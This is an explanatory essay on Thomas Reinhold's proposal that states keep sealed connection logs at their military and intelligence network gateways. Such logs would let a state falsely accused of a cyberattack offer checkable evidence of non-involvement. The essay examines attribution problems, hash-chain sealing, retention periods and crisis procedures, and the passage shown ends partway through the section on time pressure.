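# Thomas Reinhold's proposal for showing that a state was not behind a cyberattack

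## Why Reinhold asks how a state could show it was not the attacker

Thomas Reinhold, a German computer scientist and peace researcher, proposes that states keep tamper-evident logs of the connections entering and leaving their military and intelligence networks. A state falsely accused of a cyberattack could then disclose the relevant records, and the attacked state could check them before deciding how to respond.

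The proposal is part of the debate about attribution, which means deciding who carried out a cyberattack. Governments attribute attacks by combining technical traces with intelligence and political judgement. UNIDIR's *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, separates the technical, legal and political aspects of attribution. A government may be politically certain about a culprit long before it has a legal case. According to GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), by a group of European and Chinese experts, only legal attribution can establish that a state has committed an internationally wrongful act. A state that wants to use force in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter also has to know who attacked it.

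Misattribution means blaming a party that did not carry out the attack. Reinhold's scheme would give the accused state what he calls a plausible assurance of non-involvement, which is evidence that others can check and that makes a denial believable without proving it. The scheme would not find the real attacker, and so far it exists only as a concept.

### How the idea developed

Reinhold studied computer science and psychology at Chemnitz University of Technology. In 2015 he ran the Cyberpeace campaign of a German association of computer scientists. He later joined PEASEC, a research group on technology, peace and security at the Technical University of Darmstadt. PEASEC's staff page, *Dr. Thomas Reinhold (PostDoc)*, lists him as a research associate until 2024.

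Reinhold was at first more optimistic about tracing attackers than the later work might suggest. In *Internationale Kooperationsrichtlinien* ("International guidelines for cooperation"), Reinhold (2014) disputed the common view that the internet makes attackers anonymous. Every packet of data carries the addresses of its sender and recipient, and every computer is in some country's jurisdiction. With enough records, investigators could follow an attack back from network to network. If the suspect is a state, they may not need to identify the person at the keyboard, because the network of origin is already a strong clue. He cited the security company Mandiant, which in 2013 linked years of intrusions at large US companies to a unit of the Chinese military.

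Reinhold thought law and cooperation were lacking. Operators delete connection data immediately or after some days or months, many operators are based abroad, and the authorities have no fast way to request the data. He nevertheless rejected storing everyone's connection data as an intrusion on human rights. He preferred a "quick freeze", in which providers briefly store data on selected connections once there are signs of an attack.

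That remedy requires quick help from every operator along the attacker's route. Four years later, Reinhold proposed a less demanding approach in "Rethinking the Attribution Problem", a memo for the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC), an international expert body that was meeting in Bratislava in May 2018. The memo appeared that June in GCSC's *Issue Brief 2* (2018). His approach still uses connection data, but the accused state, which has an obvious interest in being believed, now supplies it from networks it already controls.

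In his memo in GCSC's *Issue Brief 2*, Reinhold wrote of "proof" of non-involvement. Ideally, he said, the data would convince others without their having to trust the accused state. He later conceded in the memo that the data could offer "only partial exoneration", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. In a 2023 article in a German journal of peace and conflict research, Reinhold and Christian Reuter, his doctoral supervisor, made the weaker claim and replaced "proof" with "plausible assurance".

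The article is also a chapter of Reinhold's dissertation, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace*, which he defended on 15 September 2023. In the dissertation, Reinhold (2023) states that he wrote all six parts of the article and developed the outline of the system, and that Reuter helped refine the research question, the argument and the structure.

### Why the traces of an attack mislead

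The internet consists of many separate networks that meet at gateways. A gateway is a computer that carries all traffic between one network and the outside. When investigators in an attacked state find a hostile connection in their records, they start with the numerical address it came from, its IP address, but it is difficult to establish what this address refers to.

Many networks give their machines internal addresses that are unique only inside the network. When one of these machines connects to the outside, the gateway replaces the internal address with one of its own, which is called network address translation. The investigators therefore see the gateway's address and cannot tell from it which machine behind the gateway opened the connection. A newer addressing standard, IPv6, could give every device its own address, but operators often mask these addresses too, for privacy or security.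 Looking up an address on a map has the same limit, because it can at best locate a network.

Even if investigators find the right machine, they may not learn who the attacker is, because attackers seldom connect to a target from their own computers. They go through a series of hijacked machines, often in several countries, and steer the attack from command-and-control servers that they have hijacked or rented. Reinhold gives the example of a hospital computer. The attacked state may identify it correctly and still not know who was using it, and a counter-attack would hit the hospital. To trace the attack one step further back, investigators need records from the computer's owner. The owner may have deleted them, or the government there may refuse to help.

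Attackers may also run a false-flag operation, planting clues to incriminate someone else, for instance by placing command-and-control servers in a particular country or writing code comments in a particular language. In January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers posing as Polish hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites with messages in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish. Microsoft later attributed the operation to a group associated with Russian military intelligence.

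None of this makes attribution impossible, and Reinhold has not taken back what he wrote in 2014. But reliable attribution of a complex attack often takes several months of forensic work, some of it dependent on other countries, as Reinhold (2020) told the German parliament's defence committee in *Stellungnahme von Thomas Reinhold für den Verteidigungsausschuss am 14.12.2020*. A government whose power grid is failing will want to act much sooner, and is then likely to fill the gaps in the evidence with what it already believes about its rivals.

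Most technical research on attribution tries to shorten those months with better intrusion detection, shared databases of attackers' habits or machine learning. It aims to identify the attacker, whereas Reinhold asks how a state that was not responsible could credibly show that it wasn't.

Investigators tracing an attack start at the victim and work backwards through one machine after another, without the cooperation of the machines' operators. If the attacked state instead wants to check the denial of a particular rival it suspects, it can search the records from that rival's gateways for connections to its own systems or to the servers that took part in the attack. The intermediate steps then matter much less. However, a successful check only removes, or at least weakens, the case against one suspect, and the attacker remains unknown.

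### The attacks in Saudi Arabia and Ukraine

Reinhold illustrates the danger with two attacks on industrial systems, which appear in both the memo and the article.

In August 2017, attackers targeted the control systems of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Earlier attacks on such systems had often tried to manipulate a process quietly, but this one was presumably meant to cause explosions that would destroy equipment and could have killed people. It failed because the attackers had made a programming mistake. Investigators blamed Iran because of earlier incidents and the hostility between Iran and Saudi Arabia. Reinhold objects that several other states, including Russia, had the skills to carry out the attack. Press reports suggested that the Saudi side feared a second attempt and had to decide quickly how to respond. The two governments had had few official channels since the 2016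 attack on the Saudi embassy in Tehran, so Iran would have had few ways to get a denial to anyone who might believe it.

The other case is the attack on five Ukrainian power supply companies on 23 December 2015. The attackers interfered with the control systems and disabled the companies' call centres, so customers could not find out what was happening. Up to 230,000 people lost electricity for between one and six hours. Ukraine was already in open conflict with Russia, and Russian hackers were suspected immediately because the attackers' IP addresses pointed to Russia. IP addresses are poor evidence for the reasons above. Reinhold remarks in the memo that a third party could have laid the trail, because it was so obvious and appeared during the conflict.

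The 2023 article stops there, although the US government had by then named culprits in both cases. In October 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a Russian state institute, over Triton, the malware used in the Saudi attack. In March 2022 the Justice Department unsealed charges against one of the institute's employees. According to the indictment, the malware targeted the safety systems that shut a plant down when conditions become dangerous, and an error in the attack triggered emergency shutdowns. In the Ukrainian case, the Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in October 2020 with a series of attacks, including the 2015 attack on the power grid.

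These accusations come from one government, and no court has tried the defendants. If the accusations are right, the first suspicion was wrong in the Saudi case and correct in the Ukrainian one. The reasoning was much the same both times (a tense relationship, a usual suspect, thin technical evidence), which supports Reinhold's view that such reasoning is unreliable. But it is not worthless, because the usual suspect is sometimes guilty, and a scheme for clearing suspects has to allow for that possibility.

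The cases give less support to the other half of the argument, that misattribution leads to escalation. The Ukraine case did not involve misattribution, and the wrong suspicion in Saudi Arabia had no reported military consequences. The article omits the memo's sentence on this point: "Thankfully, it did not lead to an offensive reaction."

### Does misattribution lead to escalation?

Research on cyber conflict gives reasons to doubt that cyberattacks usually lead to military escalation. In survey experiments with Americans, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) found less support for retaliating with force after a cyberattack than after a physical attack that did the same damage. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2019) compared records of cyberattacks and fighting in eastern Ukraine, with additional data from Syria, and found that the cyberattacks had little or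 no effect on the fighting. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan (2023) explain the lack of escalation by arguing that cyber operations take long preparation, have mostly limited effects, and are secret, which lets both sides ignore them.

Reinhold came to a similar view when he reviewed Russia's war on Ukraine. Before 2022, experts' expectations of cyberwar had ranged from little more than espionage to attacks that would partly replace soldiers. Reinhold found that Russia opened the war with concerted cyberattacks but still preferred conventional force, even when it targeted critical infrastructure in 2022. He thinks this probably had to do with Russian planning failures and strong foreign support for Ukraine's defences, so he is careful about generalising. Still, he concludes that a full cyberwar in place of ground forces is rather unlikely.

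His two cases are also unusual because both intrusions reached the systems that run a plant's machinery, which are separate from the office networks used for e-mail and invoices. *The Attribution Dividend*, a paper from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, notes that the vast majority of intrusions affecting critical infrastructure never reach those systems. An attack on office networks can still disrupt operations, however. The US company Colonial Pipeline stopped delivering fuel after a criminal group's ransomware attack on its ordinary IT.

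This evidence counts only partly against the proposal. The finding about Ukraine concerns how useful cyberattacks are to a state already at war, when attribution hardly matters any more. Reinhold is worried about an earlier stage, when rivals expect the worst of each other and have no working channel for a crisis. He names India and Pakistan as an example. The studies of escalation are more relevant, but they mostly describe restraint after attacks that did limited damage, when restraint is easier. Too few states have faced something like an explosion at a chemical plant, blamed on a neighbour they are not talking to, for us to say how they would behave. The evidence does rule out the stronger claim that misattribution commonly leads to war. The risk in any one incident is probably small, but the harm could be very great, so it is reasonable to guard against it if the precautions are not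 burdensome.

Retaliation can also fall far short of war. In Reinhold's own country, Germany, the governing parties promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to expand "active cyber defence" within the limits of the constitution, and in 2026 the federal government has been planning the powers to do so. The term covers measures that reach into computers abroad to stop an attack, for example by disabling the server that controls it. In his 2020 statement to parliament, Reinhold argued against relying on such measures. Nobody can tell reliably from the outside what a computer is for or which other computers depend on it, so the damage is hard to limit. A prepared attacker will have spare servers anyway, some of them placed with third parties. He also warned that hasty conclusions could lead to reactions against states that had nothing to do with the attack.

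His logs would reduce only part of that danger. In 2014 Reinhold quoted the American security scholar Herb Lin, who said that the attribution a state needs depends on what it intends to do. A state has to identify the machine to switch off a hostile server, and the government responsible if it wants to punish one. If German authorities disabled a hijacked hospital computer, logs from the accused state's military gateways would not have protected the hospital. The logs would matter if the authorities or their allies then attacked the networks of the state they believed was responsible.

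## What would be logged, where, and for how long

The logs can help in such a case only if they cover every route from the accused state's military and intelligence networks to the outside. *Preventing the escalation of cyber conflicts* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2023) describes which gateways would keep a log, what it would contain and how to protect it against later changes, but doesn't specify most of the numbers.

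### Which gateways keep a log

A large network usually contains smaller ones with their own gateways. Reinhold and Reuter put the logs at the outermost gateways, where data leaves the state's network for someone else's. Traffic between two barracks on the same military network doesn't reach these gateways, so it doesn't need to be logged. Connections to computers abroad pass through them, so a single log at each gateway covers all the machines behind it.

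The proposal only works if every exit from the network is logged. If a military network has six gateways to the commercial internet and only five keep logs, an attacker inside it can use the sixth. Reinhold and Reuter call an unlogged exit a hidden channel. In one place they also ask for logs at the gateways of subnetworks, but these seem necessary only where a subnetwork has its own exit.

Military forces and intelligence services would have to keep logs, because they are under direct state control and are the bodies likely to operate in foreign networks. Internet providers, companies and private users would be exempt. In 2014, Reinhold had already rejected storing everyone's connection data, and he and Reuter now warn that any wider logging would open the way to surveillance and censorship. They think some governments might still use the scheme as a pretext for monitoring their whole population,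 but argue that such governments would find another pretext without it.

Under the exemption, an intelligence officer could avoid the logged gateways by working from a rented flat with an ordinary internet connection.

### What a record contains

The gateway has to read the addresses on every packet of data to forward it. For each connection, it would store the times of opening and closing, the two endpoints, the amount of data and, if available, the type of application. It would not store the content. An invented record could look like this:

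```
opened 2026-03-14 02:17:08 | closed 02:19:41 | from 192.0.2.57 | to 198.51.100.23 | 48,211 bytes | HTTPS
```

A machine inside the network connected to an outside computer for about two and a half minutes, and they exchanged about 48 kilobytes over the encrypted protocol that websites use. It is impossible to tell from the record whether someone was reading the news or sending commands to a hijacked server.

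Reinhold and Reuter want the gateway to record every connection, including those that outside computers open. Incoming connections matter because attackers often program a hijacked machine to contact them, so that the victim's computer appears to have started the exchange.

### What cutting addresses down to the subnet hides

Even without content, such records are sensitive. From a few weeks of them, a rival could estimate how many machines a military network has, what services they run and which places they usually connect to. Reinhold and Reuter therefore suggest shortening the addresses to the subnet, the block of neighbouring addresses to which a machine belongs:

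```
opened 2026-03-14 02:17:08 | closed 02:19:41 | from 192.0.2.0/24 | to 198.51.100.0/24 | 48,211 bytes | HTTPS
```

The ending "/24" stands for a block of 256 addresses. A reader of the log can no longer tell which machine in the block opened a connection, or whether several connections came from the same machine. The log still shows the times, the volume, the type of traffic and the two networks, which are what an investigator needs to compare it with the traces of an attack. Shortening also works with the newer IPv6 addresses. It suits networks that keep changing their machines' addresses to confuse intruders, since the block stays the same.

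Shortening the IP addresses in the log mostly hurts innocent states. Suppose the attack came through a server at 198.51.100.23. If the log has no connection to the block 198.51.100.0/24, there was none to the server either, so the shortened record is sufficient. But the block may belong to a hosting company with hundreds of customers. If someone in the defence ministry visited another customer's website that night, the shortened record looks like a possible contact with the attacker's server, and the state can't use it to rule that out. The state could avoid this by shortening only its own addresses and keeping foreign ones complete.

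An intelligence service's log is also a list of the networks it spies on, so a state that clears itself of an attack on one country may expose its operations against another. Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge this and say that shortened addresses help only in part. They add that attacks differ in the timing, number and volume of their connections, so the accused state could still argue that the operation it has exposed was not the attack in question. That may be true, but few intelligence services would want to rely on that argument.

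### How long to keep the records

The power cut in Ukraine lasted a few hours, but whoever caused it had to get into the companies' networks first, so a log covering only that day would miss the break-in. Reinhold and Reuter treat the choice of how long to keep logs as a trade-off between storage, secrecy and value as evidence, and would have the members of a future treaty agree on a common period. As a guide, they use figures from the security company Mandiant on dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices.

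They cite a worldwide average of 146 days from Mandiant's 2016 report and up to 469 days for Europe and the Middle East, then worldwide averages of 99 days for 2017 and 56 days for 2019. The worldwide figures are medians, not averages. Bruneau (2016), in *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report*, quotes Mandiant's statement that the median for 2015 was 146 days. The table in FireEye Mandiant's *M-Trends 2020* (2020) also lists the figures as medians, and gives 99 days for 2016, not 2017.

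The 469-day figure comes from a separate report on Europe, the Middle East and Africa. FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time, called it a mean in an announcement carried by Information Security Buzz and a median in a later one carried by MENA Herald.

The difference matters because a state that kept its records for the median of 146 days would have been unable to cover the whole intrusion in about half of the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2015. *M-Trends 2018* (2018) explains that Mandiant prefers the median because it limits the effect of extreme values, but those are the cases that are hardest to cover with a fixed retention period. In 2019, when the median had fallen to 56 days, 12% of the intrusions that FireEye Mandiant investigated had still gone unnoticed for more than 700 days. The longest in the Asia-Pacific region had lasted 2,854 days, almost eight years.

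Reinhold and Reuter attribute the falling figures to greater attention to security. FireEye Mandiant also pointed to the spread of ransomware and other disruptive attacks that victims notice quickly. Without the ransomware cases, the Asia-Pacific median for 2019 would have been 94 days instead of 54, so a lower median doesn't mean that spies are being caught sooner.

The latest figures show the same split more clearly. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives a worldwide median time to detection of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before, but 122 days for espionage. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), intrusions with BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. BRICKSTORM is a hidden program that attackers install on network devices that do not run ordinary security software. Mandiant now advises its clients to keep logs for much longer than the usual 90 days.

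Some state intrusions last even longer. Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that US agencies and their allies link to the Chinese state. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a joint warning by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and US agencies, reports signs that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. If records were kept for 146 days, a state accused of such an intrusion would have deleted those from the first four and a half years before anyone asked for them.

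Reinhold and Reuter partly answer this. Long operations usually need a channel that the attacker keeps open and a backdoor that has to be updated, so even a short log is likely to contain some trace of them. That makes it harder for a guilty state to look innocent, but it is less help in clearing an innocent state, because an empty log for the last five months does not rule out that the state broke in two years ago and left behind a program that needed no further instructions. A state that knew the retention period could even plan for this. A period of 146 days is therefore too short for attacks prepared over years, and at least a year, preferably several, would be more convincing.

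### How much storage this takes

A longer period is only realistic if the records are cheap to keep. Reinhold and Reuter think they are, since a record is a line of text of at most a few hundred bytes and security staff already collect most of the information. They don't calculate the total for any particular network, and leave this to future simulations. The following figures are an illustration that assumes 200 bytes per record and a constant rate of connections at one gateway:

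| Connections per second | One day | 146 days | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 GB | 252 GB | 3.2 TB |
| 10,000 | 173 GB | 25 TB | 315 TB |

Reinhold and Reuter write that there is usually one log file per gateway per day, and that these files are rarely larger than a few gigabytes. This fits the quieter gateway but not the busy one. Their conclusion still holds, because a few hard disks can store 25 terabytes and 315 terabytes is an ordinary amount for a data centre. A defence ministry with dozens of busy gateways would need more storage, but hardly enough to make the logging impractical.

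They also write that sealing the records, which the next part explains, takes up no extra space. But if the gateway stores a 32-byte check value with each 200-byte record, that adds 16%. It could instead store only some of these values and recompute the others when needed.

On cost, Reinhold and Reuter cite a 2015 German plan to make telecommunications companies keep connection data for ten weeks. The federal regulator estimated that this would cost about €100,000 for a company with up to 1,000 subscribers and up to €400,000 for one with up to 30 million. A news report they cite alongside it gives a figure of at least €260 million for German data retention in its headline. Neither estimate applies well to military networks, which have no subscribers and would keep their records for longer.

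Staffing and security probably matter more than storage. The logs would need people to maintain them and strict rules on who may read them. A five-year record of an intelligence service's connections would also be a very attractive target for other intelligence services.

### How a hash chain exposes later changes

Anyone with access to a text file can edit it, so the accuser needs a way to detect changes. Reinhold and Reuter propose that the gateway sign the log cryptographically as it grows. They do not specify the method, but refer to earlier work on secure logs, which usually relies on a hash chain.

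A hash function, H, turns any text into a short string of fixed length that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding two texts with the same one is practically impossible. For each new record r_i, the gateway computes

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)
```

where the two bars mean that it joins the previous fingerprint and the new record before applying the function. Every fingerprint therefore depends on all the records up to that point. At intervals, the gateway signs the latest one with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one.

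Take a log of three records, of which the second, r2, shows a connection to a foreign power company. Someone later changes the destination to a weather service. With invented fingerprints, shortened to four characters, the result is:

| Fingerprint | Original log | Log with r2 changed |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| h2 | 4a90 | d215 |
| h3 | e35b (signed) | 06fa |

An investigator who recomputes the chain from the changed log gets 06fa, but the signature is for e35b. Removing r2 would also give the wrong final value. The state can still let old records expire normally if it keeps the last fingerprint before the oldest remaining record, because an investigator can check the chain from there.

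The gateway has to shorten addresses for secrecy before it seals the records, because any later change would break the chain. Reinhold and Reuter also want the accused state to be able to filter out irrelevant records before it discloses the log, but removing records would break a simple chain too.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a 1998 paper by the American cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey, offers a way round this. Their design encrypts each entry and builds the chain from the encrypted entries. An investigator can then check that the whole log is complete and unchanged while receiving keys only for certain entries. If Reinhold's scheme used this design, the accuser would still not know what was in the entries that the accused state chose not to unlock.

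Reinhold and Reuter also want to seal the logging rules, the settings that determine which connections the gateway records. Otherwise an operator could set the gateway to ignore all connections to 198.51.100.0/24, carry out the attack, and restore the old settings the next day. The chain would still be intact because nobody had changed a record. If the gateway also logs its rules, or a fingerprint of the logging program, an investigator can see that the settings changed on the night of the attack. This assumes that the gateway actually applies the rules it logs.

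### When the owner of the log is the suspect

Hash chains and signatures protect a log from people who don't control the keys, but here the accused state controls everything. Schneier and Kelsey mainly addressed a different case, in which an honest machine keeps a log and an attacker later takes over the machine.

Their machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a second, trusted computer elsewhere. It authenticates each entry with the current key, then replaces that key with its hash and deletes the old one. An attacker who seizes the machine finds only the current key and can't derive the earlier ones from it, so he can't forge entries made before he arrived. He can delete them, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion when it next receives the log. Entries made after the takeover are unprotected, because the attacker controls what the machine writes. Kelsey repeated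 years later that such logs work only if the machine "is honest when the logs are written," in a message that Travis H. (2006) reproduced on a mailing list in *Interesting bit of a quote*.

Schneier and Kelsey mention the case of an owner who wants to "rewrite history" on his own machine. Their protection against him depends on the trusted computer, which holds the starting key and requires a log that matches it. Reinhold and Reuter's design has no such computer. The state that sets up the storage keeps control of it, and the staff who already look after the network's security manage it.

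In the example with three records, this state could change r2, recompute h2 and h3, and sign 06fa with its own key. The investigator would find an intact chain and a valid signature. Sealing would still help against a foreign hacker trying to plant evidence, or a military unit trying to deceive its own government without access to the keys. But Reinhold and Reuter want a log that even a hostile government can trust, and sealing does not provide that because the state that owns the chain can rebuild it.

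A fairly simple remedy, not in their article, is that the state could send its latest signed fingerprint to an outside party regularly, for example every hour. Suppose it deposited e35b at noon and an accusation followed a week later. The state could still rewrite r2 and recompute the chain, but the new log would end in 06fa, which would not match the e35b held by the outside party. At 32 bytes an hour, without the signatures, 146 days of deposits from one gateway would come to about 112 kilobytes.

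The depositary could be a UN body or a neutral state. It could even be the rival, because a fingerprint reveals nothing about the connections behind it. The signature prevents the rival from inventing a different fingerprint later, and the state could ask for a signed receipt in case the rival denies having received the fingerprint. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that enter each other's fingerprints in their logs, which makes it hard for any one machine to rewrite its earlier entries. States that joined Reinhold's scheme could also log each other's fingerprints.

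Depositing fingerprints of the log would not protect records made since the last deposit, so deposits should be frequent. It also would not help if the state had left the incriminating connection out of the log from the start, because the deposited fingerprint would match the false log.

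## How the logs would be used in a crisis

Suppose a state has kept complete and honest logs, and a rival accuses it of an attack. Reinhold and Reuter work out what would happen next using a model incident with four parties: the accused state (A), the attacked state (B), the actual attacker (C) and a third party (D), whose computers C misuses. A and B distrust each other and barely communicate.

### The model incident

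B notices an intrusion. Its investigators find in their records that someone outside had access to its systems over a period T(x). The connections came from an address, IP(x), registered in D's territory. D has no part in the dispute and has never been hostile to B, so B assumes that someone else was using the machine at that address.

B can't trace the attack any further, perhaps because there is too little time, D refuses to help, or nobody kept the records that would lead from D's machine back to C. B still accuses A because of the tension between them, earlier incidents, A's threats or past false-flag operations linked to A, and signals how it might respond. Reinhold and Reuter expect political or economic measures in response to espionage and military force in response to an attack that does damage, although research on escalation gives reason to doubt that such an attack would lead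 to military force.

At this point B has no technical evidence against A. UNIDIR advises states to use circumstantial evidence, such as who benefits from an attack, only to supplement forensic analysis and never as the sole ground for an unfriendly reaction.

### What A's answer has to contain

A's logs only have to show whether any system in A's networks had a connection to IP(x) during T(x). If no record that overlaps with T(x) has IP(x) as an endpoint, there was no such connection.

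Reinhold and Reuter set three requirements for the data. The first is relevance, which means that A has to supply records of its connections with all of B's networks, with the attacked systems, and with any third-party machines that B suspects were used to control the attack. This is sensibly wider than the question about IP(x), because B may have found only one of several servers.

Sufficiency means the data cover a defined set of A's networks in enough detail for someone else to check them. This is the vaguest requirement, since in practice B decides what is enough. Timeliness means A delivers the data quickly and the data cover the whole period of the attack. These two demands can conflict if the attack lasted for months.

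### Request, disclosure and comparison

B first asks D for records from the gateways of the network where the attacking machine is. Reinhold and Reuter allow that D may have the same kind of logs. But under their proposal only military and intelligence networks would keep them, and a hijacked machine is more likely to belong to a company or a hospital. B will therefore usually have to rely on whatever records the network's operator happens to have kept.

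B then asks A for its logs of all connections through all its gateways during T(x). If B suspects several states, it asks each of them. A can also offer its logs without being asked. It can send them confidentially or publish them so that other countries can see them too, but publication would let every foreign intelligence service study A's connections. B can make its request public to put A under pressure. UNIDIR notes that when a state makes its accusation in private, the two sides can present evidence and argue about it with less damage to their relations.

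Both sides have information they want to protect. If B asks for A's entire log, it reveals little of what it has found out, but A has to hand over a great deal of irrelevant material. If B names the servers it is interested in, A can send a short extract, but a guilty A would then learn which servers B has discovered and could abandon them. A neutral body could avoid this by checking B's list of servers against A's log.

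The investigators first look for direct connections between A's and B's networks. They then look for connections between A's and D's networks, and check whether these match the traffic from D to B in time and scale. B has recorded that traffic itself, so this check works even if D does not help. Reinhold and Reuter think a simple text search is enough. They argue that attacks need many connections, so a real attack by A would be "immediately visible". If the search finds nothing, the investigators should search again more closely.

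Reinhold and Reuter consider the tension defused if A's log contains no outgoing connections to the attacked system during the attack and if nothing links the attack to A's connections with D's network. B should also search the incoming connections, as the relevance requirement implies. The gateways' clocks also have to agree closely, or matching connections will appear to be minutes apart.

### An invented example

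On the evening of 9 June 2026, a power company in B loses control of a substation. The company's gateway has recorded three connections from a machine at a hosting company in D. The addresses in this example are reserved for documentation, so they belong to no real network. The attack is also much shorter than most real ones.

| Opened | Closed | From (D) | To (B) | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:04:10 | 22:09:55 | 198.51.100.23 | 203.0.113.40 | 1.9 MB |
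| 22:31:02 | 22:58:47 | 198.51.100.23 | 203.0.113.40 | 22.4 MB |
| 23:15:20 | 23:16:05 | 198.51.100.23 | 203.0.113.40 | 0.3 MB |

B asks A for its records from 22:00 to 23:30. A's log contains only shortened addresses. In the first version of the story, the search gives this result:

```
all records, 22:00-23:30                      41,208
with 203.0.113.0/24 (B's power company)            0
with 198.51.100.0/24 (D's hosting company)         0
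```

Since the hosting company's whole block is missing from the log, the shortened addresses do A no harm.

In the second version, the search finds one record:

```
opened 2026-06-09 22:47:31 | closed 22:47:33 | from 192.0.2.0/24 | to 198.51.100.0/24 | 6,120 bytes | HTTPS
```

This connection occurred in the middle of the longest intrusion, but it lasted two seconds and carried about 6 kilobytes, while D's machine was exchanging 22.4 megabytes with the power company over almost 28 minutes. If someone in A had been working on B's systems live through D, the log should contain a longer connection with more data, so this one is a poor match by Reinhold and Reuter's standard of time and scale. But 6 kilobytes is more than enough for a command to a program that is already installed, so they are too optimistic in expecting an attack to be immediately visible.

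The record may also come from an innocent visit to one of the other 255 addresses in the block. People don't visit addresses at random, and B had reasons to suspect A beforehand, so the chance of guilt can't simply be taken as 1 in 256. A more useful figure is how often A's networks contact this block on ordinary evenings. If they do so in three out of ten comparable periods, a contact alone can multiply the odds that A is guilty by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If they do so in one out of a thousand, the factor could be as high as 1,000. A could therefore help itself by disclosing its earlier contacts with the block.

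If the shortened address leaves an innocent A under suspicion, A could clear itself by also revealing the complete foreign address for this one record. B could then check that the address, say 198.51.100.80, belongs to a different customer. If the address turned out to be 198.51.100.23, B would have much stronger grounds for suspicion but not proof, since a hijacked machine may also host an ordinary website.

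For this to work, the gateway has to preserve the complete address in some form when it seals the record. It could add a fingerprint of the address joined to a random number, and A would keep both secret until it needed to reveal them to B. B could then recompute the fingerprint and see that A had not invented the address afterwards. Without the random number, B could calculate the fingerprints of all 256 possible addresses and identify the right one without A's consent. Reinhold and Reuter don't describe a second disclosure, but they suggest for future research that states store the contacted networks and the other details in separate lists, so that they can release precise data on one incident without handing over the rest.

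### What a clean result establishes

In the first version, B learns that the covered gateways recorded no contact with its power company or with D's hosting company that evening. If B trusts the log, it has good reason to reject the idea that someone in A's military or intelligence networks was controlling D's machine directly.

B still doesn't know who C is, and it hasn't ruled out that A reached D through another machine. The model has only one intermediary, while real attackers often use several. If A had worked through a computer in a fifth country, E, which then connected to D, A's log would contain a connection to E, but B would have no reason to look for it. B could search for connections to any destination that resemble the traffic from D in timing and volume, but a busy network would produce many chance matches. This gap seems more serious than the shared address blocks. It also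 makes D's help more important than the scheme suggests, because D's records could reveal E, and B could then ask A about E too.

Clearing A does not incriminate any other suspect. B may ask three rivals for their logs, find all three clean, and still not know who attacked it. But it would have less reason to retaliate against any of the three.

### Who could request the logs and judge them

B can judge the data itself, and in most cases probably would. UNIDIR recommends that an attacked state talk to all the states involved before it reacts, so that the accused can challenge the claim and offer evidence. Reinhold's logs would give A evidence to offer. The law of state responsibility also generally requires B to call on A to stop before taking countermeasures, which are non-military steps that would otherwise be unlawful. If A is innocent, the countermeasures themselves breach international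 law, so B has an interest in asking first.

UNIDIR also suggests that the standard of proof should rise with the seriousness of the accusation and of the planned response. B might still expel a few diplomats despite a clean log, but the log should count heavily against using force. B has no legal duty to publish its evidence, although a UN expert group said in 2021 that states "should substantiate" such accusations.

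If B is hostile, it may not accept a result that clears A. Reinhold and Reuter therefore mention a neutral party, such as a UN institution, whose findings both sides would accept. Several scholars and civil society groups have proposed an independent attribution body, modelled on the organisations that monitor chemical and nuclear weapons. In the version UNIDIR describes, the body would collect and assess technical evidence and let others decide whether a state had broken the law. It could help states with little expertise, or step in when the accused state disputes the claim.

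States haven't set up such a body. UNIDIR expects some states to be reluctant to let outsiders examine their networks, and notes that several governments have called the chemical weapons organisation's findings biased. Japan has expressed reservations about an attribution body, while Pakistan has favoured a common approach under the UN. States might agree more readily to a body that only checked A's log against a list of servers, since this would be much less work than finding the attacker, but A would still have to trust it with a record of its intelligence service's connections.

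B would also need a way to reach A, since the model assumes that they hardly communicate. The UN has a directory of contact points, officials whom other governments can reach about a cyber incident. According to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024), 92 states had named contacts by 9 May 2024, which is less than half of the UN's members. CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* reports that the EU considers the directory particularly useful where two countries have no other contact. That is the situation in Reinhold's model. A contact point could pass on B's request within minutes, but would probably not have the authority to release the logs.

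This year, states also gained a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity, the Global Mechanism. A UN working group agreed on it by consensus in July 2025 after four years of effort (Meyer 2026, *Global Cyber Security*). The forum held its first substantive meeting in July 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled meetings of the forum's two thematic groups for 7 to 11 December. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, one group deals with emerging threats to critical infrastructure and the other with the capacities states need to protect it.

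The Global Mechanism is a place for discussion and does not investigate incidents. It holds one plenary a year, which would be far too slow for a crisis. It could be useful beforehand, because states could agree there on how to request logs, how long to keep them and who may check them. The contact directory is still under development, and at the July meeting one delegation proposed further work on putting it into operation (United Nations, transcript of the *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*).

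### Time pressure and automated defences

Reinhold and Reuter expect A to be able to send its log files within minutes, which is plausible for a short attack. The busy gateway in the earlier storage estimate produces 173 gigabytes of records a day, which would take about 23 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Sending the full 146 days would take 56 hours, much longer than the power cut in Ukraine, which was over after six hours. A could send the most recent days first, or only the records that concern D and B if it knows which ones they are.

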